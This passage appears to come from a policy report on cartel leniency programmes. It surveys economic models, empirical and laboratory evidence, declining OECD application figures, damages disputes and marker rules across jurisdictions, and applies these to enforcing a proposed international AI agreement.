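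In Motta and Polo's model, leniency that ends when an investigation begins has no effect. Firms that chose to collude learn nothing new before then, so they have no reason to confess. Chen and Rey find instead that an authority should always offer some leniency before it investigates. The results differ partly because the models make different assumptions about a firm that cheats its partners. Motta and Polo assume that the authority acquits it immediately, so immunity gives it nothing. Chen and Rey assume that it remains liable for the agreement, as in the repeated game above. This is closer to American law, where a firm that secretly undercuts its cartel has still committed the offence of joining one.

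Motta and Polo point out that real conditions change more over time than their model assumes. A cautious new management might take over, or the potential fine might grow with each year of collusion until it frightens the members. Either could lead a firm to confess before anyone investigates.

An authority has to offer a bigger discount to end a continuing offence than to get a confession to a one-off crime. Someone who has committed a single crime will confess if the reduced fine is smaller than the fine he expects to pay by keeping quiet. A cartel member that confesses also gives up future profits that it might have kept by staying silent. These lost profits are part of L, and the authority has to make up for them. Motta and Polo find that when leniency is worth offering at all, the authority should waive the entire fine.

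Joseph Harrington published a model in 2008 in which the chance of a successful prosecution rises and falls over time. As Chen and Rey summarise it, leniency can set off a race to confess when that chance becomes high. The prospect of this race also deters firms from joining a cartel. A member that might have expected a 10% chance of a fine when the cartel ended now has to expect that every member will race to confess and all but the first will be fined. If two firms are equally likely to be first, each pays half the fine on average.

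Sauvagnat (2010), in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs*, finds that an authority can obtain confessions by opening investigations without letting the cartel know how strong its case is. Bluffing with a weak case presumably depends on the authority having strong evidence in enough of its other cases.

Firms may also confess after their cartel collapses on its own. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, model industries whose profits fluctuate. In an exceptionally good year, the temptation to undercut the others becomes too strong, and the cartel falls apart. Its members then have no future cartel profits to protect, and all of them apply for leniency if it would reduce their expected fine. In the reporting game, L has shrunk, so a much smaller risk of detection is enough to make them confess. Consistent with this, the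 economist Jun Zhou told Harrington and Chang in conversation that, of 110 European Commission cases between 1996 and 2012 in which a firm received leniency, only 13 involved applications made while the cartel was still operating.

### How leniency can make collusion cheaper

A fine reduction helps the offender as well as the authority. Motta and Polo find that leniency can make a cartel worthwhile under some combinations of enforcement where full fines would prevent it. The firms collude, confess if an investigation opens, pay little and begin again. Motta and Polo therefore think an authority with enough staff to deter cartels with full fines should not offer leniency. They think authorities with moderate budgets should offer it because confessions end more cartels and free investigators for other cases. An authority with a tiny budget gets nothing from the policy because it couldn't prove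 many cases against firms that stay silent.

In the repeated game, leniency would make collusion easier if every member could receive immunity. The members could collude, all confess at the end of each year and pay nothing, as long as they could restart the cartel immediately. Each would make the full 10 a year, and the cartel would hold for any δ above 0.41, compared with 0.47 before leniency existed. If only one of two members could receive immunity, each would expect to pay half of the 20 every year, which would wipe out its entire profit.

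Chen and Rey conclude from this kind of reasoning that only the first informant should receive leniency. They suggest that the lack of such a rule might explain why the American programme achieved so little before 1993. Motta and Polo attribute its early failure to leniency being unavailable once an investigation had begun. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that restricting leniency to the first firm made enforcement worse. Hammond blamed the prosecutors' discretion. The Division changed its programme in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from its history which of the three explanations is right.

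Paying the informant might help more than just cancelling its fine. Spagnolo proposes giving the first firm to report the fines that all the others pay, and shows that with high enough fines this would deter every cartel at no cost. In the repeated game with two firms, a firm that cheated and reported would gain 17 from its customers and 20 from its partner's fine. Ordinary collusion would then need a δ of at least 0.78, compared with 0.53 under plain immunity.

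Chen and Rey are more cautious because the partners might share the reward. If they took turns informing on each other, each one's fines would go to the other, and over time neither would lose anything. Collusion would again need a δ of only 0.41. Their model assumes that each firm waits its turn, but a firm that reported early could collect the reward and leave its partner with the fine. Cartel members willing to cheat on prices might well cheat on this arrangement too.

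Their solution is to waive enough of the fine to discourage ordinary collusion as much as possible without making it profitable to collude and then report. The best share to waive, in this section's symbols, is (1 − p)/(1 − δ/2). With δ = 0.8 and a 50% chance of detection, the authority should waive 83% of the fine. If the chance of detection is only 10%, the share rises to 150%, so the authority should cancel the fine and pay the informant half its amount. The terms should be more generous when detection is less likely because a potential informant has less to fear from staying silent.

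Chen and Rey concede that cartels that confess repeatedly are rare in practice, since an authority would probably watch an industry closely after catching it once. They also quote the legal scholar Wouter Wils, who imagines firms that belong to several cartels and take turns confessing whenever one of the cartels is about to be discovered. He thinks this might work where authorities can only fine companies, but would be very unattractive where executives could go to prison.

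### Threats between partners and overloaded investigators

Leniency can also help criminals trust each other. Suppose a builder bribes an official for a permit. The official could keep the money and do nothing, and the builder couldn't complain to the police without confessing to bribery. If the builder can get immunity, he can credibly threaten to report the official, who then has a reason to deliver the permit. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2006), in *Leniency policies and illegal transactions*, apply this reasoning to corruption and other illegal exchanges, and warn that badly designed leniency can enable deals that would otherwise fail for lack of trust.

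The reporting game gives the conditions for such a threat. With F = 100, L = 30, R = 0 and q = 0.1, both parties prefer silence while their scheme is running. If one cheats the other and the scheme ends, the victim has less to lose by reporting. If its L falls to 5, its threshold for reporting drops from 0.23 to about 0.05. This is below the 10% risk of detection, so it now prefers to report. The other party can foresee this and may decide not to cheat, in which case leniency would have made the partnership more stable.

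Chen and Rey give a reason to doubt that this happens often in cartels. A firm that plans to cheat can choose when to do it and confess to the authority before its partners know anything is wrong. Its partners then can't deter it by threatening to report the cartel, because it has already done so. This is probably one way that leniency protects defectors from punishment, as Spagnolo argues it does. The threat would work better against someone who has little to gain by confessing first, such as an official who would have to give back the bribe.

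Leniency can also make it harder for the authority to catch cartels in which no firm has confessed. Most models treat the chance of catching these cartels as fixed, and Harrington and Chang agree that leniency reduces the number of cartels under that assumption, provided that it raises the penalties firms expect. But in their account, that chance depends on whether the authority discovers a cartel, decides to investigate it and then wins the case. If processing leniency applications takes up lawyers' time, the authority may investigate fewer of the other cartels or lose more of those cases.

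This could undo the benefit in the repeated game. Suppose the authority discovers a quarter of cartels, investigates half of those and wins 80% of the cases, which gives the 10% chance of detection used earlier. Leniency applications then take up so much staff time that the authority investigates only 40% of the cartels it discovers by other means and wins only 40% of those cases. The chance of detection falls to 4%. Even though a cheat can still report and escape the fine, the cartel now needs a δ of only 0.46, down from 0.47 before the leniency programme. Collusion has become slightly easier, even though the authority has received many confessions and won more cases.

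Harrington and Chang assume that the authority accepts every leniency case, citing an email in which a European Commission official told Harrington that his unit pursued virtually all the cases it thought it could make. The damage is greatest if most applicants come from cartels that were already collapsing, since the authority then spends its time on conspiracies that had ended anyway. The damage would be smaller if leniency cases needed much less work than others. Harrington and Chang do not claim that every programme has this effect, and they find conditions under which leniency reduces the number of cartels, but they show that a large number of applications is poor evidence of success.

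The Justice Department seems aware of the danger. Kumar said in 2023 that the Division was pursuing its own investigations at a pace not seen in decades, partly to keep firms worried enough to confess. He also wanted prosecutors to be able to bring cases without a leniency applicant, and noted that conspiracy cases built on immunised testimony have particular difficulties.

### The same quantities in an AI agreement

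Under a proposed AI agreement, F would be the punishment that governments could credibly promise to waive, such as fines, prison or a ban on buying chips. L would include the forbidden model or hidden chips, which authorities would presumably confiscate no matter who reported them. R would cover whatever the other participants could do to the confessor, such as cancelling its contracts or, if one participant was a government, prosecuting it for revealing state secrets. The detection risk, q, would come from inspectors, satellites, intelligence services and innocent whistleblowers. If a developer valued its model far above any fine, L would be large compared with F, and the participants would stay silent unless detection was already very likely.

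## What studies of cartels and experiments have found

Officials who run leniency programmes are sure that they work. Hammond (2005), in *Cracking Cartels With Leniency Programs*, told prosecutors in Paris that cooperation from applicants had "cracked more cartels than all other tools at our disposal combined", including searches, informants and surprise FBI interviews. He also pointed to a twentyfold rise in American applications after 1993, though the starting rate was so low that this means only about 20 a year. Hammond (2000), in *Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program*, had given a lower figure of more than tenfold over five years, presumably because he started counting later.

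The Antitrust Division was changing in other ways at the same time. In *Transparency in Enforcement Maximizes Cooperation from Antitrust Offenders* (1999), Gary Spratling, one of its senior officials, said that it had moved resources to international cartels in 1995 and made them one of its highest priorities. Fines also grew. Hammond says that the largest antitrust fine before the 1993 revision was under $3 million, and that by late 2000 five companies had each paid $100 million or more. He attributes this largely to the size of the cartels that leniency had exposed, so the larger fines were partly a result of the policy, but they would also have given the next firm a stronger reason to confess.

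The officials' totals of "cracked" cases don't separate violations the Division already suspected from those nobody was looking for. The economists Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80% to 90% of American leniency applications arrived after the Division had opened an investigation. Leniency may still have been essential for proving those cases, but an AI inspectorate would need to know how often it exposes a violation that nobody was looking for.

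### Inferring hidden cartels from discovered ones

Hammond conceded in 2000 that nobody can count the cartels that enforcement prevents. Hidden cartels can't be counted either, so if an authority discovers twice as many cartels as before, it may be finding a larger share of them, or there may be more to find.

Economists partly address this problem by tracking how the number of discoveries changes over time. Suppose that 40 cartels form each year, the authority discovers 10% of existing cartels, and another 10% collapse undetected. The number of cartels settles at 200, and the authority finds 20 a year. A leniency programme then doubles the discovery rate to 20%. The authority finds 40 cartels in the programme's first year, and discoveries then fall because fewer cartels are left. If the programme also deters some firms, so that only 30 cartels form each year, the number of cartels eventually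 settles at 100. The authority then finds 20 a year, as it did before leniency, although there are half as many cartels.

Discoveries would follow a different pattern if a programme only encouraged collusion. If 60 cartels formed each year instead of 40 and the discovery rate stayed at 10%, discoveries would rise gradually to 30 a year and stay there, with no early peak.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, applied this kind of reasoning to all American cartel charges over 20 years. According to a later review, *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024), he found that discoveries peaked after the 1993 revision and then fell back to their earlier level. Miller's statistical tests are consistent with leniency having improved both detection and deterrence. This is probably the best evidence for the American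 programme, and it is much stronger than a count of applications.

Miller's evidence still comes from one country and one reform, without a comparison group. Miller shows that discoveries followed the expected path around 1993, but the shift of resources in 1995 could have caused part of the peak. The reform's effect is also hard to date because, according to Hammond, lawyers and businesses took a while to trust the new policy.

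### The European evidence

The European Commission's first programme was weaker than the American one. Hammond explained that under the 1996 notice, a firm that confessed before an investigation could expect a reduction of 75% to 100%, so it couldn't know whether it would pay nothing or as much as a quarter of a very large fine. The Commission did not make full immunity automatic for the first qualifying firm until 2002.

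*An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) tested the EU's 1996 leniency programme. The sample was 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003, according to *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014). Under the programme, investigations and prosecutions took about a year and a half less and fines were higher, which suggests firms were handing over useful evidence. But the number and duration of discovered cartels did not change as Brenner would have expected if leniency were destabilising them. A firm can cooperate once it is in trouble without having been any more likely to report its partners beforehand. Nearly all of the data predate the automatic immunity introduced in 2002, so the result is weak evidence about the stronger programme.

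Harrington and Chang derived a prediction in 2009 that makes duration a useful clue. When detection improves, the weakest cartels collapse at once, leaving the authority to discover the sturdier ones, so the average age of the cartels it catches rises. That average later falls, because even sturdy cartels don't last as long as they used to. An authority that starts catching older cartels may therefore be doing well.

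In *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, Zhou (2011) looked for this rise and fall in 126 cartels that the Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011. The table gives their average duration in months.

| When the cartel ended | Formed before July 1996 | Formed July 1996 to February 2002 | Formed after February 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1996 | 82 | – | – |
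| July 1996 to February 2002 | 101 | 27 | – |
| After February 2002 | 190 | 47 | 31 |

Cartels that formed before any leniency programme existed lasted longer if they ended under the 1996 programme, and much longer if they ended under the 2002 programme. Those that formed under either programme were short-lived. Zhou concludes that the 2002 reform improved detection and probably deterrence.

The pattern fits the theory, but sorting cartels by their start and end dates would produce much of it anyway. A cartel that formed before July 1996 and ended after February 2002 must have lasted at least 67 months. One that formed after February 2002 could have lasted at most 73, because Zhou leaves out cartels that ended after the Commission's proposals on private damages in April 2008. More generally, a 20-year cartel is far more likely to be running on any given date than a two-year one, so cartels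 that straddle a reform will look long-lived even if the reform had no effect. Zhou's full analysis estimates the chance that a cartel of a given age will end and accounts for interest rates, growth, industry and the number of firms, but it still sorts cartels by when they started and ended. Zhou also warns that only five of the European cartels formed after the 2002 reform, and adds 40 American ones to study the long run.

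Borrell and colleagues tried to improve on this with a comparison group. The EU introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain in 2008, so they could use cartels in one jurisdiction to account for general trends in the other. From 227 cases, they estimate that after leniency is introduced, the duration of discovered cartels roughly doubles in the short run and halves in the long run. This design is better than a before-and-after comparison because a recession or a change in business practice would affect both places. But their short-run group also consists of cartels that began before a reform and ended after it, and it isn't obvious how a comparison with Spain would remove that bias. The raw European average duration hardly changed, from 7.7 years without leniency to 7.8 with it.

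Their data also bear on Harrington and Chang's worry that leniency cases crowd out other investigations. The Commission began 72% of its cases on its own initiative before leniency but only 21% afterwards, when 72% began with a leniency application. The total number of cases had grown, however, and the percentages work out at roughly 28 own-initiative cases from 1969 to 1995 and 22 from 1996 to 2018. On this rough count, leniency cases came mostly on top of the others. Brenner had found that investigations became shorter, whereas Borrell and colleagues find weak evidence that they became longer, which would be a sign of strain. Their comparison is least reliable on this point because the length of investigations in the EU and Spain was already following different trends.

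The evidence above doesn't show that firms raced to confess while their cartels were still running. *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) examined 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. A late confession can still help punish the other members and compensate customers. For an AI agreement it would often come too late, because a hidden training run may take only a few weeks and the model will still exist afterwards.

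### Prices and mergers

Researchers can also get around the problem of undetected cartels by studying firms' earnings. Countries adopted leniency laws at different times between 1990 and 2012, and Dong, Massa and Zaldokas (2019), in *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers*, compared firms as the laws spread. They found that the laws reduced affected firms' gross margins (the gap between sales revenue and the direct cost of what they sold). *Busted! Now What?* (2014), an earlier version of the work, also found that more cartels were convicted. Lower margins together with more convictions are hard to explain if leniency was only lowering the expected penalty for collusion.

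Researchers can't tell from margins which firms had been colluding, though. Governments also choose when to pass leniency laws, and a government that is getting tougher on cartels may raise fines or hire investigators around the same time. Because countries passed their laws at different times, a single worldwide shock can't explain the results, but researchers still can't fully separate the effect of a leniency law from that of the other measures that came with it.

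The same study found that firms responded by merging more, and that these mergers hurt the businesses that bought from them. Firms that could no longer trust each other to keep prices high could get some of the same benefit by becoming one firm. *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions* (Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2022) found, across 63 countries, a large and immediate increase in purchases of minority shares in domestic rivals after a leniency programme began, but only where the programme was considered effective. Purchases of foreign firms and of firms in other lines of business didn't change, which makes a general boom in acquisitions a less likely explanation. *The Dynamics of Mergers among (Ex)Co-Conspirators in the Shadow of Cartel Enforcement* (Marx and Zhou, 2018) studied cartel members and found that the Commission's leniency programme seemed to speed up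 mergers between them, although usually only a minority of a cartel's members took part.

Mergers could weaken leniency in an AI agreement. In the shared-training case, a developer that fears its cloud provider will confess can buy the provider. Leniency might therefore speed up vertical integration and gradually reduce the number of parties able to use it. Competition authorities can review mergers between rivals, and an AI agreement would need a similar power.

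### Cartels in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sees every cartel, including those that no authority would have caught. Participants, usually students, act as firms and set prices for real money. Before setting prices, they can agree to discuss them with their rivals. This discussion counts as a cartel and exposes them to a fine. The experimenter can change the rules for reporting it while keeping everything else the same.

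In *Blowing the Whistle* (2007), Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten put participants into groups of three. Some groups could not communicate. The others could form a cartel under one of three rules: ordinary fines, reduced fines for those who reported (leniency), or a bonus for reporting. Leniency led to fewer cartels and lower prices than ordinary fines did, but the bonus did no better than leniency. Each group competed only once, so nobody had future cartel profits to lose by reporting.

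Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent (2008) had the same groups of three compete over many rounds, which is closer to how real cartels work. They compared four markets: one without communication, one where cartels were legal, one with ordinary enforcement, and one with enforcement and leniency. Leniency again reduced the number of cartels. The cartels that still formed broke down sooner and were less successful at keeping prices up.

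In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants compete repeatedly in pairs. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that survived. If a partner cheated, participants reported the cartel and paid their own fine in order to punish the partner. Leniency deterred more cartels but also made the surviving ones more stable, apparently because participants expected prices to collapse after a report. The surviving cartels therefore behaved somewhat like the partners in the theory of illegal exchange, where the threat of being reported discourages cheating. Prices fell to the competitive level only when participants were rewarded for reporting.

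The same four economists studied distrust directly in *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015) by varying the fine and the risk of detection separately. Without leniency, participants responded mainly to the risk of detection and the fine they could expect on average. With immunity for the first to report, the size of the fine mattered most, and a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them on its own. The economists attribute this mainly to the fear that a partner would cheat and report.

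This result conflicts with the repeated game, in which leniency achieves nothing if the risk of detection is zero, but it fits the reporting game. With F = 100, L = 30, no retaliation and q = 0, two parties who trust each other will keep quiet, but a party that thinks its partner is more than about 38% likely to report does better by reporting too. A risk of detection by the authority lowers this threshold, but suspicion can be enough by itself. If this result held outside the laboratory, it would help an AI agreement, because inspectors might find it almost impossible to detect a cluster of a few hundred chips.

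There are reasons to doubt that it would hold so strongly outside the laboratory. Students who have just met can't ruin each other afterwards, so R is close to zero. Their L is also small, since no customers will sue them and they lose only a few more rounds of profit. Real conspirators may know each other well and depend on each other for supplies. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) describes road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino who met every week from 1999 to 2005 and shared out nearly all the contracts under a written agreement of thirteen articles. Twelve of the firms jointly controlled 60% to 80% of the local asphalt supply. A firm that broke the agreement risked losing access to that supply, and an informer would presumably have been treated no better. The cartel raised prices by at least 45%, but its bids followed costs so closely that standard statistical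 tests often classified them as competitive.

Imhof and colleagues' case shows how far L and R can be from laboratory conditions, although the study did not test leniency. A cloud provider that gets most of its income from one AI developer would be in a similar position to a builder who needs asphalt. The experiments are good evidence that leniency can create distrust, but not of how much distrust it takes to overcome a threat like this.

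### Why applications fell

From the mid-2010s, firms in many countries became less willing to apply for leniency. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects figures from competition authorities, reported in *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) that applications in its members' jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. A later OECD publication, *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*, gives yearly changes up to 2024 for a wider group of countries that excludes the United States. The levels below apply those changes to a starting value of 100 in 2015, for both leniency applications and dawn raids (surprise searches of company offices).

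| Year | Leniency applications | Dawn raids |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 100 |
| 2016 | 83 | 98 |
| 2017 | 75 | 111 |
| 2018 | 78 | 113 |
| 2019 | 67 | 117 |
| 2020 | 36 | 42 |
| 2021 | 41 | 89 |
| 2022 | 50 | 83 |
| 2023 | 79 | 72 |
| 2024 | 63 | 71 |

The pandemic explains the collapse in leniency applications in 2020 fairly well, because investigators couldn't visit offices and firms had less reason to fear them. But applications had already fallen by a third before then, while raids were becoming more common, and applications recovered strongly in 2023, when raids were falling. The number of raids is only a crude measure of the risk that firms perceive, but it doesn't closely track their willingness to confess.

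The OECD has collected several other explanations. Applications might decline naturally as a programme ages, or earlier cases might have deterred new cartels. Authorities might have relied so heavily on leniency that they neglected other ways of finding cartels, which would make firms feel safer. Cartels might also have become more complex, making it more burdensome to cooperate with authorities. OECD (2022) figures for 48 jurisdictions give little support to natural decline, because older programmes tended to receive more applications, though they may also be in larger economies. Successful deterrence is harder to rule out because it would reduce applications just as a failing programme would. An authority could not tell the two apart from its caseload, which in the earlier example would not show whether 200 cartels had become 100.

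The recovery is uneven. Authorities received 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016, according to OECD (2025), and then 20% fewer in 2024. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports that Maria Jaspers, who heads the European Commission's cartel work, calls the current volume "healthy". It also notes increases in Singapore and Canada. All three British cartel cases in 2025 began with an immunity or leniency application, as did two of the Commission's three. These shares mean little with so few cases, and they would also be high if the authorities were finding hardly any cartels by themselves.

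### The dispute over private damages

Many lawyers blame the decline on lawsuits from customers, who can use a firm's confession as a starting point. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Cartel Enforcement Policy and Practice*, written by lawyers, dates the European decline mainly from 2014, the year of an EU directive that made damages claims easier. It says the directive and the "explosion of private damages litigation" are a more likely cause than better behaviour by firms. Business at OECD, which represents companies, also blames private claims, along with the cost of applying in many countries at once and those countries' inconsistent rules.

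Damages claims became more widespread. The International Competition Network (2019), an association of competition authorities, surveyed its members and outside advisers in 2017 and 2018. Of 33 authorities, 31 said that such claims were possible in their jurisdictions. The replies suggested an upward trend, though few authorities had statistics.

Two OECD experts writing in Competition Policy International (2022) found mixed evidence for the lawyers' explanation. The decline in applications accelerated where private damages were new, as that explanation would predict, but it was just as stark in the United States, where customers had been able to sue for triple damages for decades. The later recovery also counts against damages as the whole explanation, since customers could still sue in 2023. Damages may still have discouraged many firms from applying.

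The United States has tried to reduce this cost without removing it. A 2004 law known as ACPERA spares a leniency applicant from triple damages only if it also helps customers with their lawsuit. A civil court decides whether the help was sufficient long after the firm has confessed, so the firm can't be sure of the relief when it is deciding whether to confess. Hammond's argument about predictability applies here too. The lawyer John Taladay's article in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019) is titled "Why ACPERA isn't Working and How to Fix it".

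Britain's Competition and Markets Authority wants to go further. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, it has urged the government to give the first applicant full immunity from private damages, because it fears that these claims often outweigh the benefit of a reduced fine. In the reporting game with F = 100, L = 30 and no retaliation, a party reports once the risk of detection passes 23%. If 20 of the 30 in L are damages that the first to confess no longer has to pay, F rises to 120, L falls to 10, and the threshold drops to about 8%.

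The European Commission opposes the idea, and Jaspers has given two reasons. Victims would lose part of their compensation, and the Commission would lose evidence. It often needs several firms to confess before it can prove a case, and she thinks a "larger carrot" for the first would "chill the interest" of the rest. A latecomer can still get a reduced fine in the EU, but it would face the damages claims without the firm that started the case, and might have to cover part of that firm's share. Jaspers believes existing incentives are enough when combined with investigations that the Commission starts itself. She also reports that Asian companies have started applying again after stopping for several years.

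Her concern about evidence would matter little in the chip-diversion case if the broker confessed first, because inspectors could go straight to the chips. It would matter more in the shared-training case if the data-centre host came forward first, because the authority would also need the cloud provider's records and should therefore leave the provider a reason to cooperate.

Immunity from damages would also reduce L less under an AI agreement than in a cartel case. An illegal training run has no overcharged customers who could sue, although a developer's investors or business partners might. Most of L would come from losing the model and the chips, which immunity from damages wouldn't prevent.

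The British proposal needs an Act of Parliament. If it passes while the EU keeps damages in place, economists could compare leniency applications in Britain and the EU. That comparison would test the lawyers' explanation much better than the worldwide decline does.

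## Markers and filing races among several authorities

A firm that wants immunity in the United States, Britain and the EU has to apply to all three, and each authority keeps its own queue. When the firm first finds signs of a cartel, it rarely knows enough to confess fully. Its lawyers may need weeks to interview staff and read old emails, and another cartel member could confess in the meantime. Most authorities therefore let the firm hold its place with a marker. The OECD's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programmes* (2014) compared 56 jurisdictions and found leniency programmes in 53 and markers in 43.

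### From first call to final letter in the United States

An American application starts when the firm's lawyer contacts the Antitrust Division. Under the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, the lawyer must name the client, report that the client has found some information suggesting a criminal antitrust violation, and describe the conduct in general terms. The lawyer must also identify the industry, product or service precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available. If a manufacturer finds emails in which a sales manager discussed prices with a rival, "car parts" would probably be too vague, because the Division could have several investigations open in that industry. "Door hinges sold to carmakers" would let the Division check whether another hinge maker had already applied and, if none had, hold the manufacturer's place ahead of later applicants.

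If nobody else holds a marker for the same conspiracy, the Division can grant one. It commonly allows 30 days, according to the OECD, but considers how many employees the lawyers must interview, where the documents are and whether it is already investigating. It can give more time to a firm making an honest effort. The Justice Department reviews each application under the version of the policy in effect when the firm received its marker.

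The firm "perfects" its marker by giving prosecutors enough information to earn a conditional letter. Powers acknowledged that this takes longer than it did 20 years ago. Prosecutors used to accept lawyers' summaries and a few incriminating documents, but now almost always want to interview several witnesses. If an employee seems unwilling to cooperate, the Division can issue the firm's letter without covering that person, who then has to earn protection separately.

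The conditional letter grants leniency as long as the firm shows that it qualifies and keeps cooperating. The final letter normally comes only after the investigation and any prosecutions have ended, so a firm may spend years incriminating itself while relying on a conditional promise. Powers said that the Division had revoked such a promise only once, from the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen.

### Filing before the facts are clear

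A lawyer can ask for a marker before knowing whether anybody committed a crime. Powers gave the example of a firm that has found messages to competitors but can't tell whether they led to a criminal agreement, or whether the agreement affected the American market. If the firm finds no offence, it can withdraw its marker or let it expire. In 19 of the 43 marker systems the OECD examined, a lawyer could find out whether a marker was available, or obtain one, without naming the client.

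Stricter requirements for a marker would screen out weak applications, but firms would lose time investigating themselves first, and some might decide not to apply. Germany asks for little and grants markers automatically. Its competition authority told the OECD that earlier fears of a flood of baseless markers had proved unfounded. The authority was judging its own system, but it would have had to process any baseless markers, so it was well placed to notice them.

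Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal enforcement at the US Antitrust Division, urged firms to seek a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, partly because a whistleblower might report it first.

A firm whose lawyer calls a few hours after another firm's gets no marker, however good its evidence. It faces prosecution like the other members, but can plead guilty and cooperate in return for a smaller fine. Powers says that the reduction depends on the value of the cooperation as well as its timing. The late firm can move into first place only if the first firm withdraws or fails to perfect its marker. Even a day's grace period would make it safer for every cartel member to wait for another to report first, although the rule looks harsh when two firms were equally guilty and equally willing to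 confess.

### The European marker

EU rules give officials more discretion. The ECN+ Directive sets common standards for national competition authorities, and member states had to write it into national law by 4 February 2021, according to the European Commission. Its chapter on leniency, *Leniency Programmes for Secret Cartels*, requires these authorities to have a marker system but lets them refuse individual requests for a marker. An applicant should give its name and address, the reason for its concern, the other participants, the products and territories affected, the nature and duration of the conduct, and any applications elsewhere, as far as it has this information. If it supplies the missing evidence by the deadline, the authority treats all of it as submitted on the date of the original request.

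The Commission's own markers are also discretionary, though according to an article in Competition Policy International (2016), the Commission grants them within a few hours if the applicant meets the conditions. Applicants have to justify the request, for instance by explaining that new managers have just discovered the cartel. The OECD quotes the Commission as reasoning that firms should race to provide evidence, not just to get a place in the queue. The American Bar Association objected in 2006 that collecting the required details was a "pre-race obstacle course" that could take days or weeks.

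The Commission's approach may produce better applications, but an official's discretion adds to the firm's risk. Competition Policy International also describes cartels covering several products, particularly in finance, as something of an obstacle to the Commission's use of markers.

In the EU, a late applicant whose evidence widens the case can sometimes get more than an ordinary fine reduction, because the Commission may disregard the extra facts when it sets that firm's fine. Covington's *ECJ provides guidance on key cartel questions* (2021) reports a judgment confirming that this partial immunity requires evidence that clearly and significantly expands the infringement. The judgment also left little scope for later changes in the ranking of applicants, so a firm gains little by delaying its application in the hope of such a change.

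### One cartel, several queues

No single filing covers every jurisdiction, because an authority can waive only its own penalties. The US Justice Department, for example, can't cancel a Japanese fine. Even inside the EU, national authorities and the Commission enforce the same competition rules in parallel, as the preamble to the ECN+ Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1*, 2019) explains. The OECD's comparison shows how much leniency rules varied in 2014.

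| Authority | Usual time to perfect a marker | Could later applicants reserve a place? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days | No |
| European Commission | Case by case | No |
| United Kingdom | Case by case | Yes |
| Canada | 30 days | Yes |
| Japan | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Germany | 8 weeks | Yes |

The International Competition Network recommended in 2009 that authorities extend the deadline for applicants acting in good faith, and warned that inflexible deadlines might discourage early reporting. The OECD found extensions clearly available in only 15 of the 43 systems. Authorities also stopped granting markers at different stages. Japan stopped once it had carried out searches, whereas Chile continued until it took the case to court.

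A firm can therefore be first in one country and second in another. One firm's lawyer might call the authority in Washington on Monday afternoon, when the Tokyo office is closed. A second firm could then call the Tokyo office on Tuesday morning, which is still Monday evening in Washington, before the first firm has finished translating its application.

An incomplete filing can have the same effect. The law firm De Brauw (2019) describes a company that told the European Commission about collusion in road freight forwarding but left it out of its Italian application. Another company reported it in Italy and got full immunity there. The EU's Court of Justice held that the application to the Commission did not bind the Italian authority. A company in this position can hardly deny conduct it has already confessed to another authority, and the OECD suggests that it may cooperate less fully as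 a result.

The ECN+ Directive offers some protection through summary applications. A firm that has applied to the Commission about a cartel affecting more than three member states can send each national authority a short description of the cartel, its members and the likely location of the evidence. The authority checks whether anyone else has applied and, if nobody has, tells the firm so. The firm then deals mainly with the Commission. If the Commission decides not to pursue the case, or part of it, the firm can submit a full application to the national authority. The full application is treated as filed on the date of the summary if the summary covered the same products, territories and period as the filing with the Commission.

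The company in the Italian case would still have had to mention road freight in Italy. It would also have had to send a summary, possibly in another language, to the national authority of every other country where it wanted protection. De Brauw concludes that the new rules fall short of the single filing companies had asked for.

Authorities investigating the same cartel usually want to search offices on the same day, since a raid in one country warns cartel members in the others. But they keep leniency applications confidential, so they can discuss one with each other only if the applicant signs a confidentiality waiver. Many programmes require a waiver at some point, although the OECD found that only Britain expected one at the marker stage. A firm that has lost the filing race in one country may be reluctant to let another authority send its confession there.

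A written confession is also risky because American customers who sue a cartel can demand documents in a defendant's possession, custody or control, which might include a statement the firm wrote for Brussels. The directive therefore requires national authorities to accept statements orally, or in another form that leaves the applicant without a copy. Typically the firm's lawyer dictates the statement, and the authority records it and keeps the recording. This procedure does not protect emails the firm already has.

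### What split priority costs, and a proposal to end it

In this example, firms A and B have run a cartel that affects the territories of three authorities. Each authority can impose, or waive, a sanction of 40 on each firm, so the removable sanction, F, is 120. The remaining loss, L, is 30, the detection risk, q, is 30%, and there is no retaliation. If both firms stay silent, each expects to lose 0.3 × (120 + 30) = 45.

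Firm A can file with one authority today, but the other two want details it doesn't have yet. Once A files, B may find out and rush to file with the other two. If A has an even chance of being first at each of them, it expects to lose 30 + 20 + 20 = 70. Silence costs only 45, so A waits. B would face the same calculation if it moved first, so B waits too.

Now suppose the three authorities agree to recognise each other's markers, so the first firm to file with any of them is first with all of them. Filing then costs A only 30, which is less than staying silent would cost it.

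| Expected loss to a firm | Separate queues | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|
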